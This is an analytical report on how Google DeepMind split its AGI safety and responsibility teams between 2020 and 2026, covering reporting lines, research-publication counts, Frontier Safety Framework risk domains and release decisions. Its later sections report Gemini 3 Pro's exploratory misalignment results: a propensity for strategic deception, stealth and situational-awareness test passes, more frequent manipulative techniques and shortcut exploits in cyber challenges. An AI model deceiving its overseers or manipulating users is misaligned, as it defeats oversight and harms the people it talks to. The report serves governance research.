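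King reportedly gave her staff assurances about computing power, headcount and publication. These were sensible subjects, because testers can't run large evaluations without computing power, and the other two assurances address fears of ending up like RESIN and of a dispute like Gebru's. But none of the three would let the team see a model while engineers are still building it. King can also keep her assurances only as long as she has the authority to do so, which now depends on the head of a different division.

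Google denied that the transfer would affect its safety work. It said that many of its teams worked on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

The transfer has a stronger defence than this one sentence. Most of what remained of RESIN had gone to trust and safety, which was part of global affairs when Google last described it, so the transfer may have reunited people who do similar work. Gemini now runs inside Google's search engine and many other products. A team in the laboratory sees mainly the model, whereas trust and safety sees complaints, abuse and patterns of use. Much of that evidence belongs to the human interaction layer that Weidinger and colleagues describe. King's staff also no longer report to Kavukcuoglu, the executive in charge of Gemini. Only Pichai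 now manages both sides, so Kavukcuoglu can't settle a disagreement with them on his own authority.

Google's technical AGI safety teams stayed in the laboratory. Observer reported in September that Shane Legg was leading them, and no report suggests that ASAT or the staff who do safety training for Gemini moved. These teams work in the same organization as the developers, which is what King's staff feared losing. The safety teams and the developers also share a boss.

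Kavukcuoglu said in November that leading in AI was the company's top priority and that reaching AGI first was its constant guide, according to Stephen Morris's *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, an interview published in Arabic. He credited the laboratory's recent progress partly to models that help improve themselves, and said that Google would not give up human oversight entirely, because it might lose control of a superintelligence. A reviewer could conclude that it would be uncomfortable to depend on a manager with those priorities for a promotion, but also that reviewers outside his laboratory will fall behind faster if models are improving this quickly.

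More people resigned in October, but the researchers who publicly explained their resignations objected to Google's military contracts, not to the transfer. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reported that one of them, Andreas Kirsch, also criticized the company's oversight of classified work as insufficient. Google does not appear to have published anything since September about how King's team gets access to new models.

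### Whether both of Google's reasons can be right

Google moved responsibility staff closer to model development in 2024 and away from it in 2026. The table lists these transfers alongside the earlier episodes.

| Staff | Position | Lowest manager over both them and the model builders |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical AI team, 2020 to 2021 | Google Research, alongside the builders | Dean |
| RESIN, from 2022 | Global affairs | Pichai |
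| Responsible AI teams, from April 2024 | Google DeepMind, alongside the builders | Hassabis, then Kavukcuoglu from August 2026 |
| King's team, from September 2026 | Global affairs | Pichai |

Both reasons can be right if they apply to different jobs. People who run development evaluations need to work near the engineers, because a result is useful only if someone can act on it that week. People who run assurance evaluations, which inform the decision to release a model, should work apart from the engineers so that their prompts stay secret. Google would then want some responsibility staff inside the laboratory and others outside it, which is close to the arrangement it had after April 2024.

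But Google moved King's team as a whole. If the team mainly tested finished models before release, the reason given in 2026 is good, and a written agreement could solve the access problems that staff fear. That reason applies less well to the team's research on users, which depends on knowing early what the developers plan. Google has not published how the 90 people divided their time, but some of them are probably in the wrong place whichever reason one accepts.

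Google's needs may also have changed. In 2024 the laboratory had only recently become responsible for a mass-market product and may have lacked people who understood bias, privacy and other familiar harms. By 2026 the Gemini teams could have acquired that knowledge, freeing King's specialists to serve the whole company. That would be a legitimate reason to reverse course, but Google has not given it, and the staff who asked to stay evidently thought they still had work to do at the laboratory.

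A less flattering explanation is that neither stated reason had much influence on the moves. Pichai presented the 2024 changes as a way to simplify decisions and work faster, and the responsible-AI teams moved to the laboratory at the same time as the model builders. The 2026 transfer came during a wider reorganization that was drawing DeepMind into Google. Both times, executives may have moved the reviewers as part of a plan made for other purposes, and each stated reason may describe a benefit that someone noticed along the way. No public evidence rules this out. If it is true, the next reorganization could move the reviewers again for reasons unrelated to safety.

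### How much a reporting line can explain

These episodes support one part of the argument well. Google repeatedly changed whom its reviewers answered to without announcing any change in the risks they studied. King's team took its work on both weapons and chatbot users to global affairs, so the distinction between catastrophic and social harms can't explain why Google put it there. The team's new place in the company would be a better predictor of how it would fare than the subjects it studied.

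It is much harder to show that a reporting line has changed what Google did about a dangerous model. The staff's objections in 2026 were predictions made before the move by people with a personal stake in where they worked. No public report describes a threat that the team missed because it had left the laboratory. ASAT is also a partial counterexample, because it has never been independent of the laboratory's management, yet it has helped put monitors and misuse probes into Google's systems. It probably managed this because it was close enough for engineers to trust it, so closeness may matter more than independence for this kind of work.

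A better reporting line cannot help with a risk that nobody is assigned to study. If every safety researcher at Google reported directly to Alphabet's board, the directors would still hear little about the structural risks that ASAT's plan leaves to other institutions. For such risks, the division of work matters first, because reporting lines matter only once somebody has findings to report.

Reviewers with an independent boss may still have no power. If the directors routinely defer to the chief executive, a team that reports to the board can only advise.

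The responsibility team's publications could be the first real test of the transfer, because outsiders can read them but can't see whether Gemini's developers still invite King's staff to their meetings. If the team publishes an unflattering study of Gemini's effects on its users while working in the same division as Google's lobbyists, the fears about its independence will look exaggerated. A long silence would be harder to interpret, because the team might have found nothing, lost its access or written a paper that somebody decided not to release.

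## Whether the division decided which risks got technical work

If the division between AGI safety and responsibility work determined which risks Google DeepMind's engineers studied, their research topics should have changed after Google reorganized the teams, or should differ from those at developers that organize the work differently.

Both comparisons are difficult. An increase in papers on chatbot safety after the April 2023 merger would not show that the merger caused it, because the laboratory also began building Google's main chatbot model that year and would have produced such papers however Google had arranged its teams. The April 2024 transfer of the responsible-AI teams would make a better test, because one could compare the people who moved with people who did similar work and stayed. The September 2026 transfer is too recent to test, since research begun that month could hardly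 have reached a conference yet. Comparing developers is difficult because they also differ in products, size and founders' beliefs, so a difference in their research need not come from how they organize their teams.

Nobody appears to have published either comparison. The closest substitutes are three studies that counted research papers, along with the list of risks in the Frontier Safety Framework.

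### What the companies published

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams collected work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and looked for preprints with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They kept the 80 papers that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse and put each in a single category.

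More than three-fifths of the papers were about either making better use of human feedback in training (31 papers) or interpretability (19). Another ten dealt with robustness, meaning how well a system handles unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and nine with tests for dangerous abilities. The researchers found only one paper on "model organisms", which are small models deliberately trained to misbehave for study, and none on AI control or the safety of many AI systems interacting.

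The division between AGI safety and responsibility explains little of this pattern. Nearly all of these categories fall within ASAT's remit, yet the counts range from zero to 31. Researchers who already cared about severe risks still chose human feedback over control. Work on control also grew later, though responsibility for it hadn't changed. By July 2026, ASAT and Google's security teams had built monitors for the AI agents the company uses internally.

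The division might matter for only one category, the safety of interacting AI systems, because ASAT's plan leaves structural risks to others. The search found no DeepMind papers in that category, but this result is misleading. Delaney and colleagues point out that DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and that its staff had published Melting Pot, a set of simulated situations for testing whether AI agents cooperate. The search missed such work partly because a title like "Melting Pot 2.0" contains none of the search terms.

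The search missed other Google DeepMind papers too. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the study, Arthur Conmy wrote that the data omitted about half of the laboratory's interpretability research from the period. He listed three papers he thought belonged there, plus several blog posts and borderline cases. One of the study's authors replied that the papers' titles lacked the search terms and the company's website did not link to them. He accepted this as a limitation but did not add the papers, because adding papers for only one company would have made the comparison inconsistent. Anthropic had written 12 of the interpretability papers in the study, so only a handful can have come from Google DeepMind, and three more would have noticeably raised its total.

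A more basic problem is that the study excluded work on social harms from the start, such as tests for stereotypes and hate speech and research on removing personal data from trained models. It therefore can't show whether Google DeepMind neglected those subjects. It also treats the whole period as one block, even though that period includes both the 2023 merger and the first few months after the 2024 transfer.

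In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider range of harms. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Using a keyword search and then a language model, they identified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. They also used the model to sort the 1,178 papers into eight categories, including alignment, testing, ethics and bias, and risks after deployment. Because many papers have authors at several institutions, they credited each institution in proportion to its share of the authors.

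The companies' research focused on alignment and testing, most of it on models not yet released. Ethics and bias were far more prominent in the universities' research. A peer-reviewed version based on the same number of papers, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), later appeared in the journal IEEE Access.

In a separate keyword search, Strauss and colleagues counted papers on eight subjects they considered high-risk once a system is in use. The table lists their counts and also gives rates, because the universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies.

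| Subject | University papers | Per 1,000 | Company papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 16 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
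| Copyright | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Relative to their total output, the companies published less than the universities on medicine and misinformation. The two groups published at almost the same rate on flattery, persuasion and addiction, and neither had any papers on addiction or on people forming relationships with AI. Universities don't divide their staff into AGI safety and responsibility teams, and they don't sell chatbots. If they neglected dependence on chatbots as much as the companies did, a division inside Google DeepMind is unlikely to be the main reason it published little on the subject.

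These rates are rough. Six papers is a very small number, and the search looked for words such as "addictive" and "persuasive" in titles and abstracts, so it would have missed a paper about loneliness that used none of them. The rates also depend on the choice of categories. Each paper could have only one, so several papers on flattery by chatbots were counted under alignment.

Strauss and colleagues counted 969 Google DeepMind papers with 69,453 citations, or about 72 citations a paper. The four most-cited universities in the study had fewer citations combined. Google DeepMind also produced 63 per cent of the companies' papers, so most of the study's findings about companies may reflect Google in particular. These counts cover all generative-AI research, not just safety.

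However, the same row also contains papers from the rest of Google, because the researchers combined "Google" and "DeepMind". This makes the study almost useless for a before-and-after test. If an ethics researcher moved from Google Research to Google DeepMind in April 2024, their papers are in the same row before and after the move.

Google DeepMind's output also fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues mention press reports that the laboratory may have been withholding research for competitive reasons, and they think its shift towards building Gemini probably contributed. If the laboratory published fewer ethics papers after the transfer, its researchers might have done less ethics research, or done the same amount and published less of it.

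A smaller count, Finke's *How much of AI labs research is safety*, used a Gemini model to judge 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onward by their titles, and found a slight rise in the share about safety. A commenter objected that the laboratory publishes much scientific work unrelated to Gemini, which makes its safety share look small, and that no frontier laboratory publishes most of its research on making language models more capable. He thought only unpublished data could answer the question. Finke also writes that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind seem to find it harder than others to get resources or permission to publish. This is second-hand, but it doesn't suggest that the company favoured AGI safety at the expense of everything else.

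### The same gap outside Google

Safety and ethics researchers would probably have worked apart even if Google DeepMind had put them in one team, because they do so almost everywhere. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both.

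They then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. Based on their figures for each field, about 47 of every 100 collaborations were between two safety researchers, 36 were between two ethics researchers and 17 were between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. If the same people had paired up at random, about half of collaborations would have been between the two fields.

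Some of this gap comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the terms in their papers, so when two people write a paper on jailbreaks together, both of their labels shift towards safety. This makes random pairing too low a baseline. More than half of the 4,564 authors in the network had matched terms from both fields, and the percentages are consistent only if the calculation left these people out or assigned each of them to one side.

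The connections between the fields also depend heavily on a few very prolific people, but so do those in most research networks, whatever the subject. The best-connected one per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, and the figure was still 52.9 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Their stronger evidence of a divide is that 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps from one co-author to the next, against an expected 21.5 per cent.

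The study doesn't report figures for Google DeepMind separately, and it leaves out industry reports and preprints, where much of the laboratory's safety work appears. It also misses people who read each other's papers but don't write together. Even so, it shows that the gap between the two fields extends far beyond one company. The fields have different founders and habits, and people who join Google from either field bring its habits with them.

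A company's arrangement could still have widened or narrowed the gap. Testing this would require repeating the analysis for each developer and checking whether people at companies with joint teams write papers with people on the other side of the gap more often. Roytburg and Miller's data would be a reasonable starting point, because conference papers usually list their authors' employers.

Responsible-AI research is also scarce at other companies. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed (2024) summarizes a study with three colleagues, which found that AI firms generally made little use of this research and engaged with it far less than with mainstream AI. If firms with different internal structures all neglect the same subject, a shared pressure, such as the need to sell products, is the more likely cause.

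### The risks in the Framework

The Frontier Safety Framework comes closer than research papers to listing the risks Google has promised to work on, since papers show what researchers found interesting enough to write up. If a risk has a Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google commits to testing for it regularly and to making a safety case when a model reaches that level. The list of risks has changed with each version of the framework.

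| Version | Risk domains |
|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Autonomy; biological threats; cyberattacks; machine-learning research |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; machine-learning research; deceptive alignment |
| 3.0, September 2025 | As in 2.0, with harmful manipulation added and deceptive alignment broadened to misalignment |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment as one domain |

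In version 1.0, "autonomy" meant that a model could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself. In version 2.0, Google replaced it with deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while working against them. The merger in version 3.1 makes sense because a misaligned model would be most dangerous if it were also doing the research to build its successors.

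No version has a domain for bias, invasion of privacy, emotional dependence, lost jobs or the concentration of power, and none covers structural risks as such. Ordinary misinformation has no domain either, although a large enough campaign that used a model to manipulate people could count as harmful manipulation.

Google also did technical work on these harms. Engineers train Gemini not to produce racist answers, and they did so before the Framework existed. The Framework is for severe harm, so it would have left out most everyday harms even if Google had never had separate teams. Those harms have no published threshold. If a new Gemini model made its users twice as lonely as the last one did, the Framework would not require Google to write a safety case before releasing it.

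The AGI safety side is also hard to blame for the list, since leaders from both sides oversaw version 1.0 and King helped announce version 3.0. If she thought emotional dependence needed a threshold, she either failed to persuade others or never argued for one in public.

### How manipulation got a threshold

Manipulation is the only risk in the Framework that ethics researchers had studied at length as an everyday harm. Its history shows how a subject can move between ethics work and AGI safety research.

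Two papers from the laboratory addressed persuasion in the spring of 2024. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues tested models for persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation and reasoning about themselves. Persuasion was the greatest risk, according to Strauss and colleagues' summary of the results. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues focused more on how an AI system influences people. They distinguished rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasoning, from manipulation, which exploits people's biases or misrepresents information.

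El-Sayed's paper was written by people from both AGI safety and ethics. The author list gives employers rather than teams, but the authors' other work shows which field they came from. Nahema Marchal and Arianna Manzini had helped write the three-layer scheme for evaluating social harms. Zachary Kenton had worked on alignment with Rohin Shah and Sebastian Farquhar of ASAT, and Matthew Rahtz also co-wrote the dangerous-capability tests. The paper is therefore direct evidence that people from the two fields collaborated while on different teams.

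Version 1.0 of the Framework came out only weeks after the two papers and had no threshold for harmful manipulation, and neither did version 2.0. Google added one in September 2025, about 17 months after the papers. It set the CCL at a model that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a plausible result.

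This threshold covers only part of what the ethics researchers had studied. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguished between harm caused by the outcome of persuasion and harm caused by the process. For example, a chatbot might frighten a smoker into quitting by inventing a statistic. The outcome is good, but the chatbot has deceived the smoker and taken away the chance to decide based on true information. A threshold for severe harm does not cover this case, however many smokers the chatbot deceives, because none of them is severely harmed. It also does not cover a companion chatbot that slowly makes its users dependent without anyone misusing it.

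The division did not stop manipulation from getting technical work. It may have affected which part of the subject got a formal commitment, since only the part that looked like a severe risk belonged in a document about severe risks. But a joint team writing the same kind of document could have made the same distinction.

### Other work across the boundary

The responsibility team's weapons tests are harder to reconcile with a strict division. If each team had worked only on what its name described, ASAT alone would have run these tests. But the tests are evidence about who did the work, not how much of it there was, because the Framework covered weapons from the beginning and somebody would have had to test for them.

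Structural risk is a better test of the claim, because ASAT's plan openly excludes it. In December 2025, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Distributional AGI Safety*, which considers the possibility that AGI will first appear as a network of AI agents rather than a single system. No agent in the network would be an AGI. For example, one agent might find company accounts, another analyse them and a third place trades, and together they could do the work of an investment firm.

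Such a network could be unsafe even if each agent were safe, because the trading agents could start a market crash by reacting to one another. Tomašev and colleagues propose letting agents trade inside controlled markets, with transaction rules, auditable records and reputations that agents lose by misbehaving. Institutions do much the same for people, and in its plan ASAT expects someone other than an AI developer to supply this sort of remedy.

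The paper shows that Google DeepMind's researchers were free to take up a risk set aside in its main safety plan. It is a proposal and includes no experiments on a working market. A handful of people can write such a paper without much computing power, but testing the proposal with thousands of agents would need engineers, money and a manager's approval. If the division has any effect here, it is more likely to affect whether proposals are tested than whether they are written.

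Delaney and colleagues predicted in 2024 that companies would be slow to work on this subject because it is hard to assign blame when several developers' systems cause harm together. One paper is not enough to refute that prediction. They also expected companies to need the research more as they released more agents, and that has happened since.

### Other explanations

At least four factors besides the division could have determined which risks got technical work, and each fits some of the evidence better than the division does.

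Regulation is the best explanation for the timing of the manipulation threshold. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google said that month that it would sign, and two months later it added harmful manipulation to the Framework under the same name. Drafts of the code had been public since late 2024, so Google had plenty of time to prepare.

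Regulation explains why Google made a formal commitment when it did. The division between the teams can't explain the timing, because they had been separate the whole time. But the research was under way before the first draft, so regulation doesn't explain why it began. Regulators may have chosen manipulation partly because laboratories had shown they could study it.

Delaney and colleagues think regulation also affects other subjects. European data protection law gives people the right to have their data erased, so it is useful to be able to remove information from a trained model. Delaney and colleagues name two recent papers on this by DeepMind researchers. Legal demands for explanations of automated decisions could encourage interpretability research. Companies may also want to develop their own tests for dangerous abilities so they can influence what regulators ask for.

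Commercial need probably explains the largest category in Strauss and colleagues' study. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful, and a company would have paid for it even if nobody there had worried about AGI. Commercial need also fits the table above, because factual and coding errors annoy customers, and companies outpublished universities most clearly on those errors. Strauss and colleagues noticed that Google DeepMind published a relatively large amount on privacy and security, which they attribute to its interest in selling AI through a secure cloud service.

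Profit also explains some of the gaps. Research that made models less inclined to seek power could also make them worse at managing a supply chain. A study showing that the customers happiest with a chatbot were also the loneliest would be awkward for any company with a companion chatbot to publish, however it arranged its teams. Profit explains less well why interpretability had the second-largest number of papers, since its benefits to products are indirect and uncertain.

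Ease of measurement only partly explains which risks got technical work. Roytburg and Miller describe engineers complaining that ethicists ask for things such as justice or inclusion, which are hard to turn into a change to a model. Strauss and colleagues similarly argue that testing with a set of questions with known answers only covers problems that researchers already know how to measure. Both points help explain why few people study the effects of a chatbot on a whole society. But the companies also published little on bias, even though bias in a loan system is easy to measure by changing an applicant's name and seeing whether the decision changes. Manipulation got a threshold despite being much harder to measure.

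Researchers' own interests probably had more influence at Google DeepMind than at most companies, since ASAT's members largely chose their own projects. Such interests may also help explain Anthropic's lead in interpretability. Delaney and colleagues give commercial reasons for interpretability research, including that it helps a company hire technical staff and could prepare it for stricter regulation, but they also suggest that Anthropic's focus on it may come from the company's own values and history. Similarly, DeepMind's research on groups of agents probably comes from its long interest in games.

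Strauss and colleagues combine two of these explanations. They blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that treats the model itself as the source of danger, which draws attention away from how people use it. They trace this philosophy to writers on existential risk. Their account is plausible, but they infer it from the pattern of papers and do not test it. Universities took up some of the same philosophy, as Strauss and colleagues acknowledge, so comparing companies with universities can't isolate its effect.

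Researchers' interests are the hardest explanation to separate from the division. People who worry about misalignment apply to a team that works on misalignment, its members interview them, and the team then chooses projects that interest such people. The team can therefore end up with no study of loneliness even if no manager forbids one. But DeepMind set up separate teams in 2016 and 2017 because two groups of researchers already had different interests, so those interests also partly caused the division.

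Judging by the published evidence, the division probably didn't decide which risks got technical work. Responsibility staff tested for weapons risks, the two sides studied manipulation together, and researchers worked on a structural risk outside ASAT's plan. Chatbot dependence was neglected, but universities neglected it just as much. The division may still have influenced how many people and how much computing power were assigned to each of the harms that both sides could have worked on, but counting papers can't measure either.

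### The records that could settle it

Google could settle most of this with figures it presumably has. The most useful would be the number of staff and the amount of computing power each team devoted to each risk, each quarter since 2022. These figures would show differences in resources that a bibliography doesn't, because an experiment that used thousands of chips for a month and a survey that used a laptop each appear there as one paper.

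The April 2024 transfer would then be a fair test. Suppose 20 people at Google Research had been studying bias, and 20 others at a similar career stage had already been studying it at Google DeepMind. If the first group switched to testing models for weapons risks within a year of moving while the second kept studying bias, the move probably caused the change. If both groups switched at the same time, a new law or a new Gemini model would be a more likely cause.

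Records of refused requests would help show whether researchers' interests or management decisions determined which risks got technical work. If ethics researchers kept asking for computing power to study loneliness and got it half as often as ASAT did for projects of the same size, the cause would be the people who approve requests. If nobody had asked, one would have to look at whom the teams hired. The dates of proposals matter too, since an internal proposal from early 2024 for a manipulation threshold would count against the view that Google added the threshold because of the European code.

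The same figures from one other developer with a joint team would make the second comparison possible, but companies rarely publish them. It would be easier to compare the year before the September 2026 transfer with the year after. King has given her staff assurances about headcount and computing power, so Google needs to track both for her team anyway. It could publish them by subject for those two years.

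## Whether either side could stop a model release

Google's published rules don't show whether any safety or responsibility team has a veto over model releases, so the best evidence is what happened in particular cases. Information about the early cases comes mostly from anonymous employees who talked to reporters, and about the later ones mostly from Google.

### RESIN's blocks

The clearest examples of blocked releases came from the responsibility side. RESIN, Google's former central review team, sometimes blocked ideas that it thought breached the AI Principles. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, RESIN stopped the release of AI image generators and voice-synthesis algorithms that people could have used to make deepfakes. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google was also blocking new features for analysing people's emotions.

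The article does not name the image generators. One may have been Imagen, which Google researchers described in May 2022 but declined to release, citing possible misuse and the social biases in its training data. How far each project had got matters because a research prototype is easier to stop than a product that a senior executive has promised to launch by a certain date.

RESIN could also block only the projects it reviewed. Google required every project to pass a privacy review, but most teams could choose whether to ask RESIN for advice. A manager who expected a refusal could avoid asking. RESIN still carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, so many teams either wanted its advice or felt they needed it.

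The block on image generators had ended by February 2024, when Google was offering one to the public in its chatbot. In the meantime the company had developed an invisible watermark for AI-generated pictures, and several competitors had released image generators of their own. If Google was waiting for the watermark, RESIN's objection worked as a good safety objection should, by delaying the release until a safeguard was ready. But Google may have gone ahead because its competitors' releases put it at a disadvantage for waiting, in which case RESIN could block a release only as long as nobody important objected.

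### Bard

Google announced its Bard chatbot in February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The New York Times had reported in January that a company presentation described a "green lane", which would get reviewers to approve AI products faster.

In March two reviewers on Jen Gennai's RESIN team assessed Bard's risks and recommended against releasing it. According to the Times, which cited two people familiar with the process, Gennai removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Bloomberg reported that she had overruled the assessment. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain later that month.

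Gennai disputed this account. She told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks to the document. She told Bloomberg she had then sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate, with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

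The two accounts are compatible on the main point, since Gennai could have both added risks and removed the recommendation. Her explanation suggests that she thought the recommendation did not belong there. If she was right about the rules, the reviewers never had a veto over Bard, because calling a product an experiment took the decision away from them. The people who decided included those who wanted the product. They may have had good reasons, since a limited release can reveal faults that internal testers miss, but they received the reviewers' assessment without its recommendation.

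Responsibility staff could change how Bard talked, although they could not keep it from the public. A company report credits RESIN with prompting a decision to limit the chatbot's use of personal pronouns, so that users would be less likely to treat it as human. A change like this is much easier to win because the product team can still launch.

RESIN did not get to review another model of this importance. After the 2023 merger, Google DeepMind's own Responsibility and Safety Council handled ethical reviews of Google's most advanced models, including the first Gemini.

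### Two releases that outsiders challenged

In February 2024, users of Gemini's image generator found that it drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War. Within days of the complaints spreading, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Explaining the decision, senior vice-president Prabhakar Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

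No public report describes an employee who tried to stop this feature before launch. The fault came partly from tuning meant to prevent a social harm, the tendency of image generators to draw mostly white people, so responsibility staff may have seen the tuning as a success. Sundar Pichai called the results unacceptable and promised better launch procedures and more testing. Hassabis expected the feature to return within weeks, but Google did not begin restoring it until late August, and then only for some paying users.

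This was the longest known withdrawal of a Gemini feature, and it shows that Google would switch something off if it caused enough embarrassment. It is poor evidence that either side had a veto, because the pressure came from the public and the harm had already happened.

A year later, Google drew complaints for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the company had promised to be open about such information. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the laboratory had run both development and assurance evaluations before the release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google's product managers also called the model experimental, as Gennai had called Bard.

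The card appeared about three weeks after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. They wanted the company to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, whatever the company called it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute.

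None of these critics could delay the model, because people were already using it. They may have contributed to the stricter rule in version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, which came out less than a month after the letter. The rule required a safety case before every external release of a model at a Critical Capability Level (CCL), not just before general availability. Google did not link the change to the criticism, and it had probably been drafting the new version for months.

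### Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a release in much more detail. Google tested the model in the four areas of severe risk that version 3.0 of the framework covered, and tested it less formally for misalignment.

| Risk | Main results | Alert threshold | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accurate answers, but usually without enough new or complete detail to help an attacker much | Not reached | Not reached |
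| Cyberattacks | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, but none of 13 more realistic ones | Reached | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Changed people's views more than flashcards did, but no more than the previous model | Not reached | Not reached |
| AI research | Clearly better than Gemini 2.5 on two tasks, but low overall | Not reached | Not reached |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth | Not given | Not reached |

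The cybersecurity result came closest to being a reason to stop a release. Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the twelve hard challenges, each testing a single skill such as writing an attack for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of them, counting a challenge as solved if any of 75 attempts succeeded. Google's specialists cautiously included two challenges where the model had found an unintended shortcut, because they thought it could probably have succeeded without one.

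They then used 13 new challenges, each simulating a whole attack from reconnaissance to repeated break-ins. The model completed none of them, so Google concluded that it had not reached the CCL. A complete attack is a better test of danger than an isolated skill. But the results were preliminary, and Google could no longer have relied for reassurance on the old test it had used for earlier models.

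The weapons finding also depended on a change in what Google measured. Google at first could not rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the weapons CCL, though further analysis convinced it that the model had not. Deep Think set off the alert but Gemini 3 Pro did not, even though Gemini 3 Pro was notably better at one set of biology questions about cloning. Under version 3.0, Google assessed how much additional harm a model would be likely to cause in the real world, rather than mainly what the model knew.

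The question is sensible because a model can be good at cloning problems and still be useless to an amateur with no laboratory skills. Google had early results from a randomized trial, run by an outside laboratory, in which novices did physical laboratory work with or without help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. But whoever wrote the new definition had as much effect on the release as anyone who attended the launch meeting, because a safety researcher who is worried about a model has no rule to point to if it doesn't set off an alert.

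Google did fund some research whose results might have been inconvenient. In the manipulation study, 610 people either talked to a chatbot or read flashcards with arguments about the same topic. The researchers measured whether participants changed their opinions, and whether they would donate to a cause or sign a petition. In a separate test with simulated users, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not testers told it to persuade. Gemini 3 Pro was no more effective at changing people's minds, so the result had no formal consequence for the release.

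Outside testers also found that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's specialists agreed that users might occasionally encounter this, but judged that the model was too bad at hiding its actions and understanding its situation to do severe damage. The misalignment tests had no agreed pass mark, because Google considers the methods too new. Google has named some of its outside testers for Gemini 3, including Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, but has not said that any of them could have delayed the launch.

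The report is much less specific about who accepted the risk. Google DeepMind writes that "we deemed" the model acceptable and that the launch was "reviewed and approved through Google's internal decision making processes", but it doesn't name a council, team or executive. The Launch Review forum is the body most likely to have accepted the risk, but it is unknown whether anyone from ASAT or Helen King's team opposed the launch there.

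The release of Gemini 3 Pro is weak evidence about whether anyone could block a launch. Google concluded from its own results that the model had not reached any Critical Capability Level (CCL), so the Framework did not require a safety case, and nobody had to decide whether to delay the launch over a clear warning.

### Gemini 4 Argon

The next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was late for a different reason. It had missed three release dates by August 2026, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Three Google DeepMind engineers blamed the company for not giving coding enough priority. There is no sign that any of the company's several safety teams caused the delay.

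Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. At first, only vetted cybersecurity specialists in its Fairwind Program could use the model, because its skill at finding and repairing software flaws could also help someone exploit them. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to unreleased models and would keep working on Argon's safeguards in the meantime. Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach".

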